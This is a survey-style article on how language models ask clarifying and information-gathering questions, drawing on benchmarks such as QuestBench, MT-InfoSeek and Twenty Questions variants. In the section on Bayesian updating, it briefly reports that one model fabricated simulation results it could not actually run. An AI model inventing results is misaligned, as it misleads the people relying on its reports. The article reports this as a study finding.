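Potash told the Questioner to divide the remaining paragraphs evenly but did not say how. In one game with 1,024 paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol began by asking whether the subject's name started with a numeral or a letter from A to G. With at least 64 paragraphs, questions about the spelling or order of titles made up 25.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions, 21.6% of Kimi K3's and 3.1% of Grok 4.6's. The other three models never asked such questions, and no model asked them with 16 paragraphs or fewer.

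These questions can have excellent EIG because the Questioner can count titles to find an almost even split, and the Answerer needs only the title to reply. But they do not guarantee a win. In games with at least 64 paragraphs, Kimi K3 won 28 of 40 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 25, while Gemini 3.8 Flash won 27 without asking any of them.

When GPT-4.1 was told to split a list evenly, it sometimes asked whether the item's name started with a letter from A to M or had more than seven characters. *Game of Thought* calls such questions unnatural and tests a second prompt that discourages them and no longer demands an even split. With this prompt and no planning method, GPT-4.1's worst-case search lengthened from 11.7 to 13.8 turns on a list of common things but stayed at 7.8 on a list of dog breeds.

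In an earlier version of the paragraph game, networks could win with questions that made little ordinary sense. Potash and Suleman (2019), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Sentences*, trained two small networks to identify one of four sentences with two questions. The networks won 82% of games using one-word questions with no clear connection to the sentences. When Potash and Suleman also rewarded words that appeared in exactly two of the four sentences, the questions became more meaningful, but the win rate fell to between 70% and 79%.

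The value of a question about spelling depends on who has to answer it. Such a question is a sensible way to find a file whose name the user remembers, but a patient can't say whether an undiagnosed disease starts with a letter before M. A test meant to predict performance in diagnosis-like situations should hide the names from the Answerer, or at least report spelling questions separately.

### How small errors add up

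Small error rates add up over a long game, as the Answerer's did in Affordance20Q, and a budget of exactly log₂ N questions leaves none for recovering from an error. In a trial game with 32 paragraphs, the Target was the paragraph about Vocento. Opus 5's first two questions split the paragraphs 16/16 and then 8/8, but the reply to the second wrongly placed Vocento outside Europe. Opus 5 used its last three questions to narrow a group that no longer contained the Target, so its final guess was wrong even though it was the only paragraph that fitted all five replies.

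Potash summarises the results of the five leading models with the formula

win rate = p^R

where R is the number of rounds and p, the chance that a round succeeds, is 0.928. But 0.928 to the tenth power is 0.47, while the published curve gives 56% for ten rounds. The published values instead match 1.17 × 0.928^R, so the curve has a second parameter. It even predicts a win rate of 101% for the smallest games.

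| Paragraphs | Rounds | Observed wins (%) | Published curve (%) | 0.928^R (%) | 0.949^R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 95 | 101 | 86 | 90 |
| 16 | 4 | 90 | 87 | 74 | 81 |
| 64 | 6 | 75 | 75 | 64 | 73 |
| 256 | 8 | 62 | 65 | 55 | 66 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 55 | 56 | 47 | 59 |

The last column shows the best single-parameter curve, fitted in the same way. It predicts about 115 wins in the 140 games with up to 32 paragraphs, but the models won 128. The observed win rates imply that about 97% to 98% of rounds succeeded in these smaller games, and 94% to 95% in games with 128 paragraphs or more. This weakens Potash's conclusion that larger games are harder only because they have more rounds.

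The difference seems to come mainly from the replies. The chance that a round's question separated the Target from its competitors was almost the same with 16 paragraphs (97.4%) as with 1,024 (96.8%). With 16 paragraphs, none of the five leading models lost a game because of a wrong reply, but with 1,024, wrong replies or wrong inferences caused seven of their 18 losses. Each size used only one set of documents, so the difference may come from the documents rather than the number of paragraphs.

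The formula also assumes that each round fails independently, and the paper contradicts itself on whether Potash tested this. According to the abstract, he tested it and found that the failure rate was flat across rounds and that one failure did not make the next more likely. But in the section on the fit, he writes, "We do not test the independence assumption." A flat failure rate alone would not establish independence, because if some Targets are much harder than others, failures can cluster in the games with hard Targets even when every round has the same average failure rate.

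Extra questions can protect a search from wrong replies. Suppose the Answerer may give at most one wrong reply in k questions. Each candidate can then produce k + 1 different sequences of replies, one without an error and one for an error in each position. To tell N candidates apart, no two candidates can share a sequence, so N(k + 1) cannot exceed 2^k, the number of possible sequences. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) cites a proof that, for even N, the smallest k that meets this condition is also enough if the Questioner may ask about any group of candidates. The Questioner then needs seven questions for 16 candidates and 14 for 1,024, compared with four and ten when every reply is correct.

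### Finding the error without knowing the Target

The two-candidate check requires the Target, which an assistant doesn't know during a conversation. When a user rejects its suggestion, the assistant learns that something went wrong but not where. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduces LOCI, a method that estimates which earlier step excluded the Target. The paper focuses on replies that the assistant misinterpreted, but the calculation is the same if the reply itself was wrong.

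The method considers each remaining candidate in turn and works out which steps must have been wrong if that candidate is the Target. Suppose the candidates are again a bat, an eagle, an otter and a shark. The assistant has recorded no to "Can it fly?", no to "Is it a mammal?" and yes to "Does it live in water?" It suggests the shark, and the user rejects it. If each recorded answer has a 90% chance of being right, each candidate gets a factor of 0.9 for every answer it fits and 0.1 for every answer it contradicts:

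- **Otter:** 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, because it contradicts only the answer about mammals.
- **Eagle:** 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, because it contradicts the answers about flying and water.
- **Bat:** 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, because it contradicts all three.

The answer about mammals is wrong if the Target is the otter or the bat. Together they have 0.082 of the total weight of 0.091, so the probability that this answer is wrong is 90%. Each of the other two answers has an 11% probability of being wrong. The assistant can discard an answer that is very likely to be wrong, ask the user to confirm a doubtful one, and keep the rest.

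Morosini and colleagues tested LOCI on failed games of Twenty Questions that Llama 3.1 8B had played on four topics. Recovery took 8.1 further turns on average, compared with 41.8 when the model started again and 20.2 when it checked its answers with the user one by one, latest first. LOCI was also better than Llama at locating Llama's errors. When every suspect answer had to be confirmed with the user, LOCI's ranking of suspects led to the Target in 41% fewer turns than Llama's ranking. LOCI needs a list of candidates that includes the Target. These free-form tests used two small models from 2024 and 2025, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, so stronger models may be better at finding their own mistakes.

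## Testing whether a model knows what is missing and when to stop

In the games described so far, many questions could help, so the tester had to work out how useful each one was. Another kind of test takes a problem with a definite answer and removes a fact needed to solve it. The tester then knows in advance which question the model should ask, and can tell when the model has enough information to answer.

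Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. It needs to ask how many she had at first. Asking how many she ate would waste a question, because the problem already includes that number. The problem is incomplete but not ambiguous, since it has only one reasonable reading.

### QuestBench: one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) applies this idea in four sets of problems that each need one more fact to be solved. The model picks its question from a list. In the logic problems, it is given some facts about an imaginary person called Alice and rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, she is stubborn", and has to find out whether she has another property. In the planning problems, it has to rearrange blocks in as few moves as possible without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. The other two sets contain school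 arithmetic problems, one written as equations and the other in words.

| Player | Logic (% correct) | Planning (% correct) | Equations (% correct) | Word problems (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50 | 42 | 98 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37 | 47 | 97 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 8 | 95 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29 | 20 | 48 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 24 | 97 | 87 |
| Search program, up to 5 steps | 81 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
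| Search program, up to 10 steps | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers summarise the results on logic and planning as 40% to 50%, but only the best models scored that high. They ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores don't describe current models. They suspect arithmetic was easier because the problems are smaller and developers may have trained models specifically on such problems.

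A model might pick the wrong question because it can't solve that kind of problem. To check this, the researchers restored the missing fact, had each model solve the complete problems, and then counted its question choices only on the problems it had solved. In planning, GPT-4o picked the right question in 33% of the 2,275 problems that remained, compared with 24% of all problems. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the figure rose from 47% to 54%. Both models still often failed to identify the missing fact in problems they could solve once they had it.

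The same check left the logic scores almost unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because models could often pass by guessing. The complete logic problems have yes/no answers, and a model passed if it solved any one of several versions. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, picked the right question only 0.1% of the time but passed the check on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems.

A list of questions also makes the task easier, because the right one is always on it. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) provides no list. Each of its 2,310 maths problems lacks one fact, and the model has to request it in its own words from a second model that holds only that fact. In a problem about a number sequence, for instance, a request for the missing second term succeeds, but a general request for help does not. Al Bateh and Saab separately counted the problems where a model never obtained the fact and those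 where it obtained the fact but still answered wrongly, and they found both.

### Minimal sufficient sets

When several facts are missing, the tester needs to know which ones together are enough to determine the answer. Huang and colleagues call a group of facts sufficient if learning them settles the answer, whatever they turn out to be. A sufficient group is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller group would settle the answer.

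For example, suppose that in their game with four swimming animals, the model may ask only about gills, eggs and feathers, and the shark belongs to a species that lays eggs.

| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Facts needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Yes | No | Gills |
| Dolphin | No | No | No | Eggs |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | Feathers |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No | All three |

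No two of these facts are sufficient. Without gills, the model can't tell the shark from the turtle. Without eggs, it can't tell the dolphin from the turtle, and without feathers, it can't tell the penguin from the turtle. The minimal sufficient set therefore contains all three facts, and the problem counts as having three missing facts. (The paper gives the penguin as the animal that needs all three, but feathers alone identify it.)

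A model needs three questions only in the worst case. If the Target is the shark and the model asks about gills first, it can stop after one question. A tester therefore can't tell from the number of questions whether a model stopped too early. Huang and colleagues instead measure sufficiency, which is whether the facts the model obtained leave only one possible answer. If a model learns only that the animal has no gills and then guesses "turtle", the guess may be right, but the information was insufficient.

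### MT-InfoSeek: one to four missing facts

Huang and colleagues published their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, in August 2026. Its 5,251 problems produce 9,006 games, because many problems have several possible Targets.

| Domain | Problems | What the model has to work out | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 600 | Whether Alice has a certain property | 1–3 |
| Arithmetic | 3,480 | A number that depends on several linked equations | 1–4 |
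| Gene regulation | 800 | How a network of genes settles, or the final state of one gene | 1–4 |
| Medicine | 370 | The recommendation at the end of a diagnostic pathway | 1–4 |
| General knowledge | 1 | The Target in Twenty Questions | Not fixed |

The tests covered GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a range of open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Some also included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

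### Noticing a gap and knowing what fills it

In the first test, models read a logic problem and estimated how many more facts they would need, without asking for any. Every problem in this set was incomplete, and models answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. However, a model that always reported a gap would never have made this mistake.

QuestBench mixed complete and incomplete problems, which better tests whether models can tell them apart. About 42% of its planning problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered "not sure" in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. Those models are older, and planning was hard for them, but the newer result doesn't show that models recognise when a problem is complete. A model can also notice in its reasoning that information is missing and answer anyway, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap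 in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores the reasoning and the final answer separately.

Models were much worse at estimating how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. The options included two lower numbers and two higher ones, so they do not explain the bias.

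Huang and colleagues then had models list the facts they would need. When models could choose up to four, none named exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts or 20% of problems with three. Telling models how many facts were missing helped only a little, and GPT-5's score on problems with three missing facts fell from 17.5% to 16.5%. Weak logic doesn't explain these scores, since Qwen3.5-27B solved all the complete problems but found the right pair only 20.5% of the time when it had to name two missing facts.

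An exact match is a strict standard, because two right facts out of three score nothing. When GPT-5 had to name three facts, it found 49% of the needed ones on average. Most of the logic problems also have several minimal sufficient sets, and the researchers ruled out all but one. Their choice of set seems to matter little, since four models' sufficiency in later conversations changed by at most 7 points when the researchers chose different sets for the same problems.

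QuestBench provides more evidence that noticing that information is missing and identifying what is missing are different abilities. Across its four sets of problems, the correlation between the two was only 0.09 to 0.29.

### Why final accuracy hides weak questioning

In the main test, the model asks for one fact at a time and decides when to answer, within a limit of ten turns. The table shows the results for logic problems with three missing facts. The "expected" column gives the calculated accuracy of a model that always answered correctly when it had enough information and tossed a coin otherwise.

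| Model | Sufficient information (%) | Correct answer (%) | Expected correct (%) | Average questions | Kept asking after it had enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 4.7 | 81.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high reasoning) | 90.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 5.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 5.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.3 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 4.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 2.8 | 27.0 |
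| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 3.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 3.7 | 23.3 |

The expected and actual scores differ by less than 3 points for all seven models. Gemini 3 Flash answered two-thirds of the problems correctly, although it had enough information for only two-fifths. Lucky guesses also shrink the differences between models. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 55 points in sufficiency but by only 30 in accuracy.

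The gap between how often a model has enough information and how often it answers correctly is extreme in the gene problems that ask whether one gene ends up on or off. With four missing facts, Qwen3.5-35B never obtained enough information but was right 48.5% of the time. The two rates are closer in arithmetic because numerical answers are harder to guess. On the harder arithmetic problems with one missing fact, Qwen3-30B had enough information in 46% of games and answered correctly in 49%.

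GPT-5 also did far better asking one question at a time than listing the missing facts in advance. With three facts missing, it reached sufficiency in 95.5% of games when it asked one at a time, while its advance lists matched the missing facts exactly in 16.5%. The comparison favours asking one at a time, because extra questions don't count against sufficiency. But replies also help a model choose its next question. When Huang and colleagues gave models a fixed number of questions in logic and gene regulation, spreading the questions over several turns often worked better than asking them together.

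A model's sufficiency in one domain is a poor predictor of its sufficiency in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the weakest models in the logic table but the best on the gene problems. With four missing facts, it reached sufficiency in about 91% of those games, while GPT-5 reached it in 63% or 52%, depending on the type of problem.

### Stopping too early

Some models answered before they had enough information. On the harder arithmetic problems with one missing fact, Qwen3-30B asked an average of 0.46 questions, so it answered many problems without asking anything. On the logic problems, GPT-5 usually asked more questions than it needed to. This protected its accuracy in a test that did not penalize extra questions, but a user would have to answer them.

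The instructions for the logic and gene problems also warned models that the initial information was insufficient. Without this warning, sufficiency in the logic problems fell by 14 points for Qwen3-4B but by only half a point for GPT-5-mini. The main results may therefore overstate how well small models would do without the warning.

To see how much early stopping contributed to failure, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked as many questions as there were missing facts. The model could still choose its questions freely. With three missing facts, Qwen3-30B's sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.0% to 65.7%. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B improved by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. Stopping early was a large part of Qwen3-30B's problem, but the model still failed in almost half the games when it had to continue.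 Each rejection also signaled to the model that it didn't yet have enough information, and a user might not be able to give that signal.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) points out that systems that gather information usually rely on some measure of confidence to decide when to stop. But confidence can be high when the evidence is still insufficient. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,050 published medical cases in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* A model receives the facts of a case one by one and, after each, either waits for more or chooses one of ten diagnoses. The researchers used only cases for which three other models agreed on when the facts first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one.

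The researchers tested nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered before the evidence was sufficient in 25% of cases, the lowest share, and Qwen3-8B did so in 99%, the highest. When seven of the models used their reasoning mode, each answered too early in at least 94% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73% to 37%. When the researchers made models wait until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on the cases they had answered too early rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

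These models only had to wait to get the next fact, so their early answers show that a model can misjudge when to stop even when it doesn't have to think of a question. Some models also made the opposite mistake and kept waiting after they had enough evidence.

### Recovering from a poor first question

Models can recover from a poor first question. In logic problems with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared games where the first question asked for a needed fact with games where only the second did. The share of games in which the model obtained enough facts to solve the problem differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models, and by no more than 10 for the other two. But the comparison leaves out games where the second question also failed to ask for a needed fact, so it doesn't show that models usually recover.

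A model was more likely to recover by asking for a needed fact on the second turn if a larger share of the facts it had considered asking about, in its reasoning before the first question, were needed ones. General remarks in that reasoning that more information was necessary had almost no predictive value. This fits the listing test, where models noticed that information was missing far more easily than they identified what they needed.

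Persistence mattered more as the number of missing facts grew. Across models, the correlation between sufficiency and the number of questions rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. Over the same range, the correlation between sufficiency and the quality of the first three questions fell from 0.60 to about zero. Part of the benefit of persistence is automatic, because information that is already sufficient stays sufficient when a fact is added. The correlations are imprecise because there are so few models.

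### The order of questions in medicine

The medical problems come from 59 diagnostic decision trees, in which each finding determines what a doctor should check next. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. The researchers hide the last few findings on a patient's path through the tree and add irrelevant questions from other trees to the list of permitted ones.

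The table shows GPT-5-mini's accuracy with three missing findings. The model had to rely on its own medical knowledge in one version of the test and could read all 59 trees in the other. The number of games is in brackets.

| Needed findings obtained | Order of questions | Correct without the trees (%) | Correct with the trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Same as the tree | 82 (61) | 98 (243) |
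| All | Different | 62 (60) | 93 (15) |
| Some | Same as the tree | 53 (210) | 69 (103) |
| Some | Different | 26 (31) | 80 (5) |

Without the trees, GPT-5-mini was 20 points more accurate when it obtained all the findings in the right order than when it obtained them all in a different order. Huang and colleagues conclude that a wrong order lowers accuracy. Not knowing the diagnostic pathway could also explain the gap, since it would make a model more likely both to ask in the wrong order and to misinterpret the findings. The gap shrank to about 5 points when the model could look up the pathway in the trees, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the model obtained all the findings in a different order in only 15 of the games with trees, too few to measure the remaining effect well.

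Feng and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by rearranging the facts that came before the point of sufficiency, without changing any of them. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes were probably ordinary instability, since models also responded differently to an added repeated fact than to added irrelevant text in 5.5% to 34.4% of cases, although neither contained new information. The experiment did not measure whether one order led to better diagnoses.

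### Slow progress late in Twenty Questions

Twenty Questions has no fixed set of missing facts, so Huang and colleagues tracked the remaining entropy instead. It fell quickly while models established the broad category of the Target, but for most models it fell more slowly in later turns. AR-Bench and Affordance20Q showed a similar slowdown.

Progress must slow once little uncertainty remains, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. In the games with everyday Targets, every model finished with an average of more than 1 bit of entropy, enough for another even split. Late questions also became harder to answer clearly, because neither yes nor no was a good reply for a growing share of the likely candidates. In one game, Qwen3-4B established that the Target was something like a bear, then went back to candidates that earlier replies had made implausible.

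The researchers compared the questions themselves using normalised EIG, the share of the remaining entropy that a question should remove on average. As mentioned earlier, they checked this score against one annotator's judgement, using 200 pairs of questions. Each pair contained one question from Qwen3-30B and one from GPT-5-mini, written at the same point in the same game. The annotator saw the candidates and the earlier replies and chose the question that would narrow the possibilities more.

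The annotator chose the higher-scoring question in 153 pairs (76.5%), compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident and about 71% otherwise. The score reflects something a person can recognise, but it is too rough to settle which of two similar questions is better. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

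### Giving different models the same transcript

Models that asked better questions generally won more games, but models with similar question scores could have very different results. The table covers games with 111 everyday Targets and GPT-5-mini as the Answerer.

| Questioner | Average normalised EIG | Targets identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.205 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.203 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.177 | 48 |
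| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.167 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20B (medium reasoning) | 0.156 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.156 | 23 |

Gemini 3 Flash identified far more Targets than Qwen3-30B, although its questions scored only slightly higher. The 12-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini is less certain because it comes from only 13 games.

Huang and colleagues tested whether models differ in how well they use replies. They gave each transcript of a finished game to several models, which had to name the Target without asking more questions. Stronger models named it more often from the same transcripts, so some of the original failures happened because the Questioner drew the wrong conclusion from useful information. The Battleship researchers found the same weakness in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout when they let a program choose the shots.

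A stronger model may also have a better sense of which Targets a game is likely to include, so its advantage may not come entirely from reading the replies more carefully. A tester can check this by having each model guess without a transcript. A tester can also have one model guess from transcripts that different Questioners produced. Differences in its success then reflect what those Questioners found out, rather than how well each could use it.

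## Why models ask weak questions

Some searches fail because of wrong replies or wrong conclusions, but in many tests the questions themselves ruled out too few possibilities. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each predicts a different pattern of results.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards immediate answers | Few questions by default, but many when a prompt encourages them | Comparisons of training stages, which measure how often models ask |
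| The model loses track of the candidates | Better questions once it can see which candidates remain | Experiments that show it the list |
| It misjudges how a question splits the candidates | Good questions among those it thinks of, but a poor choice between them | Experiments in which a program chooses |
| It favours one hypothesis | Questions that can only confirm its guess | Experiments with prompts that encourage opposite tests |
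| It guesses too early | Better results when the tester makes it continue | Experiments that block early answers |
| It does not plan ahead | Questions that are good one at a time but add up to a long search | Comparisons with optimal play |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. Comparing weak models with strong ones does little to distinguish between the explanations, because a stronger model may be better in all six respects. Experiments that change one supposed cause are more informative, although some also change other things.

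### Training that rewards immediate answers

Developers usually train a chat model first on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's preferences between replies (preference optimisation). *STaR-GATE* (2024) attributes the shortage of questions to the second stage. This stage optimises one reply at a time, but the benefit of a question comes only in a later reply, so a model learns to answer from the opening request alone.

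*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how much less often GPT-3.5 asks questions than people do. GPT-3.5 was given 300 conversations in which a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader spoke with someone, and it wrote the next message for the teacher, supporter or persuader at each point. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. A prompt designed to correct this raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions to 42.3%, so the model could ask more often than it did by default. However, it often asked at points where people had not.

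The researchers also compared models at different stages of training and concluded that supervised fine-tuning did not help and that preference optimisation made the shortage worse. Their figures for emotional support are less clear. A Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of messages after supervised fine-tuning and 16.0% after preference optimisation, but this difference could be due to chance. It asked clarifying questions in less than 1% of messages at both stages.

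This cause would affect how often a model asks questions, but it can't easily explain why a model asks weak ones in a game that requires a question every turn. The evidence also comes from 2023 models, and developers have changed their training methods since.

### Answering before the task is complete

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested whether models do worse when a user reveals a task gradually. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user wants to know how long it will be before Jay has 60 snowballs. Jay can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes.

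The 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%, which is larger than these averages imply. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts at a task were only slightly worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew considerably.

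The experiment shows that gradual disclosure lowers performance, because the tasks were the same in both conditions. The evidence for why this happens is weaker, because it comes from analysing the conversations. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed solutions too soon and then relied on them too heavily. For example, a model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting must later change its answer to five. The simulated user kept revealing facts whether or not the model asked for them, so the test shows the harm of answering early but does not measure the quality of questions.

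Blocking early answers tests more directly whether guessing too early causes failures. On Huang and colleagues' logic problems, it helped Qwen3-30B a great deal but GPT-5-mini hardly at all. Guessing too early has therefore been shown to cause failures in some models but not in others. Models may guess too early because they underestimate how many facts are missing.

### Reasoning and the list of candidates

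In 2023, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated the EIG of ChatGPT's questions in Twenty Questions, but they tested only GPT-3.5. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, from January 2026, compares several open models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each game, the Target is one of the world's 40 most populous cities, arranged by region, subregion, country, state and city. Each model played 120 games per condition, three for each city, and could ask up to 30 yes/no questions per game. Qwen3-8B answered the questions and removed the cities that each reply ruled out.

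In half the conditions, the Questioner saw which cities remained, while in the others it saw only the conversation and had to think of the cities itself. The game ended when the Questioner named the Target. The starting entropy was 5.32 bits, so even with perfect questions, a game would take more than five turns on average.

| Questioner | Wins with list (%) | Turns with list | Gain per turn with list (bits) | Wins without list (%) | Turns without list | Gain per turn without list (bits) |
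|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 77 | 16.0 | 0.42 | 8 | 29.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 100 | 8.9 | 0.65 | 94 | 15.8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, no reasoning | 100 | 8.0 | 0.70 | 10 | 29.1 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, reasoning | 100 | 7.1 | 0.78 | 93 | 14.9 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 100 | 9.3 | 0.64 | 81 | 18.7 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on word games, no reasoning | 100 | 9.6 | 0.63 | 78 | 17.2 | 0.40 |

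Reasoning helped most when the model could not see the list. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched it on and off in the same model. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are separate models whose training also differed. Llama won 81% of games without reasoning or the list, so reasoning was not essential. Extra training on word games hardly changed Llama's results.

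Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained little information per turn, but its questions were better than that figure suggests. Over a whole game without the list, they yielded an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits. The remaining uncertainty was less than a choice between two cities, yet the model named the right city in only 8% of games. Much of the benefit of reasoning may therefore have come from recognising the answer and finishing the game. The prompt may have added to the problem, because it told models to avoid questions that reveal the Target, even though they could win only by naming it. However, the models with stronger reasoning gained more information early in the game, which suggests that they asked better questions too.

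Seeing the list helped every model, as the tracking explanation predicts. Qwen3-30B Thinking needed half as many turns with it. But the models also learned from the list which 40 cities were possible, and this could have helped them choose better questions, since a question that halves the world's cities may not halve these 40.

The paragraph game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* separates the two effects better, because the Questioner saw every paragraph but had to work out which ones were still possible. The six models, all from 2026, rarely guessed a paragraph that the replies had already ruled out, so losing track of the candidates seems to have been a minor problem for them.

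More reasoning did not lead to more wins in that game. With 1,024 paragraphs, Grok 4.6 generated 4.5 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, and each won five games out of eight. This is compatible with the results for cities, because a model may benefit from some reasoning but gain little from more. The comparison is also between different models, so we can't tell from it what would happen if one model reasoned for longer.

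### Judging how a question splits the candidates

In the study of cities, the reasoning models considered five to ten questions per turn and asked the most informative of them on 19% to 36% of turns, depending on the model and condition. That is roughly twice the rate expected from choosing at random, but it still suggests that models are poor at judging how informative their own questions are.

The researchers scored each idea by its realised gain, which depends on the Target, rather than by its expected information gain (EIG). When the models could see the list, the best ideas averaged 1.11 bits for Qwen3-8B and 1.40 bits for Qwen3-30B Thinking, although no yes/no question has an EIG above 1 bit. An idea can therefore count as "best" because of a lucky answer, and a model that always chose the idea with the highest EIG could still miss the "best" one.

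The Battleship experiment provides stronger evidence. When a program chose among questions that Llama-4-Scout had proposed, the average expected information gain (EIG) of the questions asked almost doubled. The model could evidently produce much better questions than it usually asked, so poor estimates of how a question would split the possibilities are a cause of weak questions in at least some models.

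### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

A model can judge a question's value only as well as it knows which candidates are still likely. Filbry and colleagues tested the effect of poor updating by comparing models with a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own questions or experiments. They ran 40 games of Twenty Questions about animals and 40 trials in ProteinWorld, their simulated laboratory, and compared how much probability each player gave to the correct answer at the end.

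Without reasoning, all five open models finished at least 30 percentage points behind the program in both settings. Turning on reasoning narrowed the gap for each of the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B then matched the program in the simpler version of ProteinWorld. In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it fabricated the results. It matched the program when it could run code.

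This is experimental evidence that reasoning and tools improve the whole process of searching and updating, but it does not show how much the questions improved. A model that chose perfect experiments but misread the results would also give the correct answer too little probability. In ProteinWorld, newer models without reasoning often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

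Filbry and colleagues also found that models' beliefs were more consistent when their earlier answers were in the same chat. The researchers asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 90% and above 95% with critics. When each question came in a separate chat, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model may therefore contradict itself when it has to estimate each probability afresh, even if it can apply the rules of probability.

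In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to follow Bayes' rule in sequential tasks. To find out whether poor updating causes weak questions, a study of this kind would also have to compare the questions a model asks before and after training.

### Tests that can only confirm a guess

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each set fitted the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase, but many people guessed something narrower and kept proposing sets that fitted their guess.

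Such a test can provide no information. Suppose three rules are equally likely: all numbers are even, each number is two more than the last, or the numbers increase. The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits all three, so the reply is certain to be yes and the expected information gain (EIG) is 0. The sequence 5, 7, 9 breaks the first rule but fits the other two, so its EIG is 0.92 bits.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they played with and without reasoning. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds and stated its current guess before every test. All 11 mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess, with 14 to 72 contradicting sets for every 100 fitting ones. Models that tried more contradicting sets found the rule more often, but this is only a correlation.

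To test the cause, the researchers used two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they told the model to take a property of its last set and try the opposite, and in the other, to describe both the hidden rule and its complement.

| Models | No special prompt (% solved) | Try the opposite (% solved) | Describe both rules (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42 | 55 | 57 |
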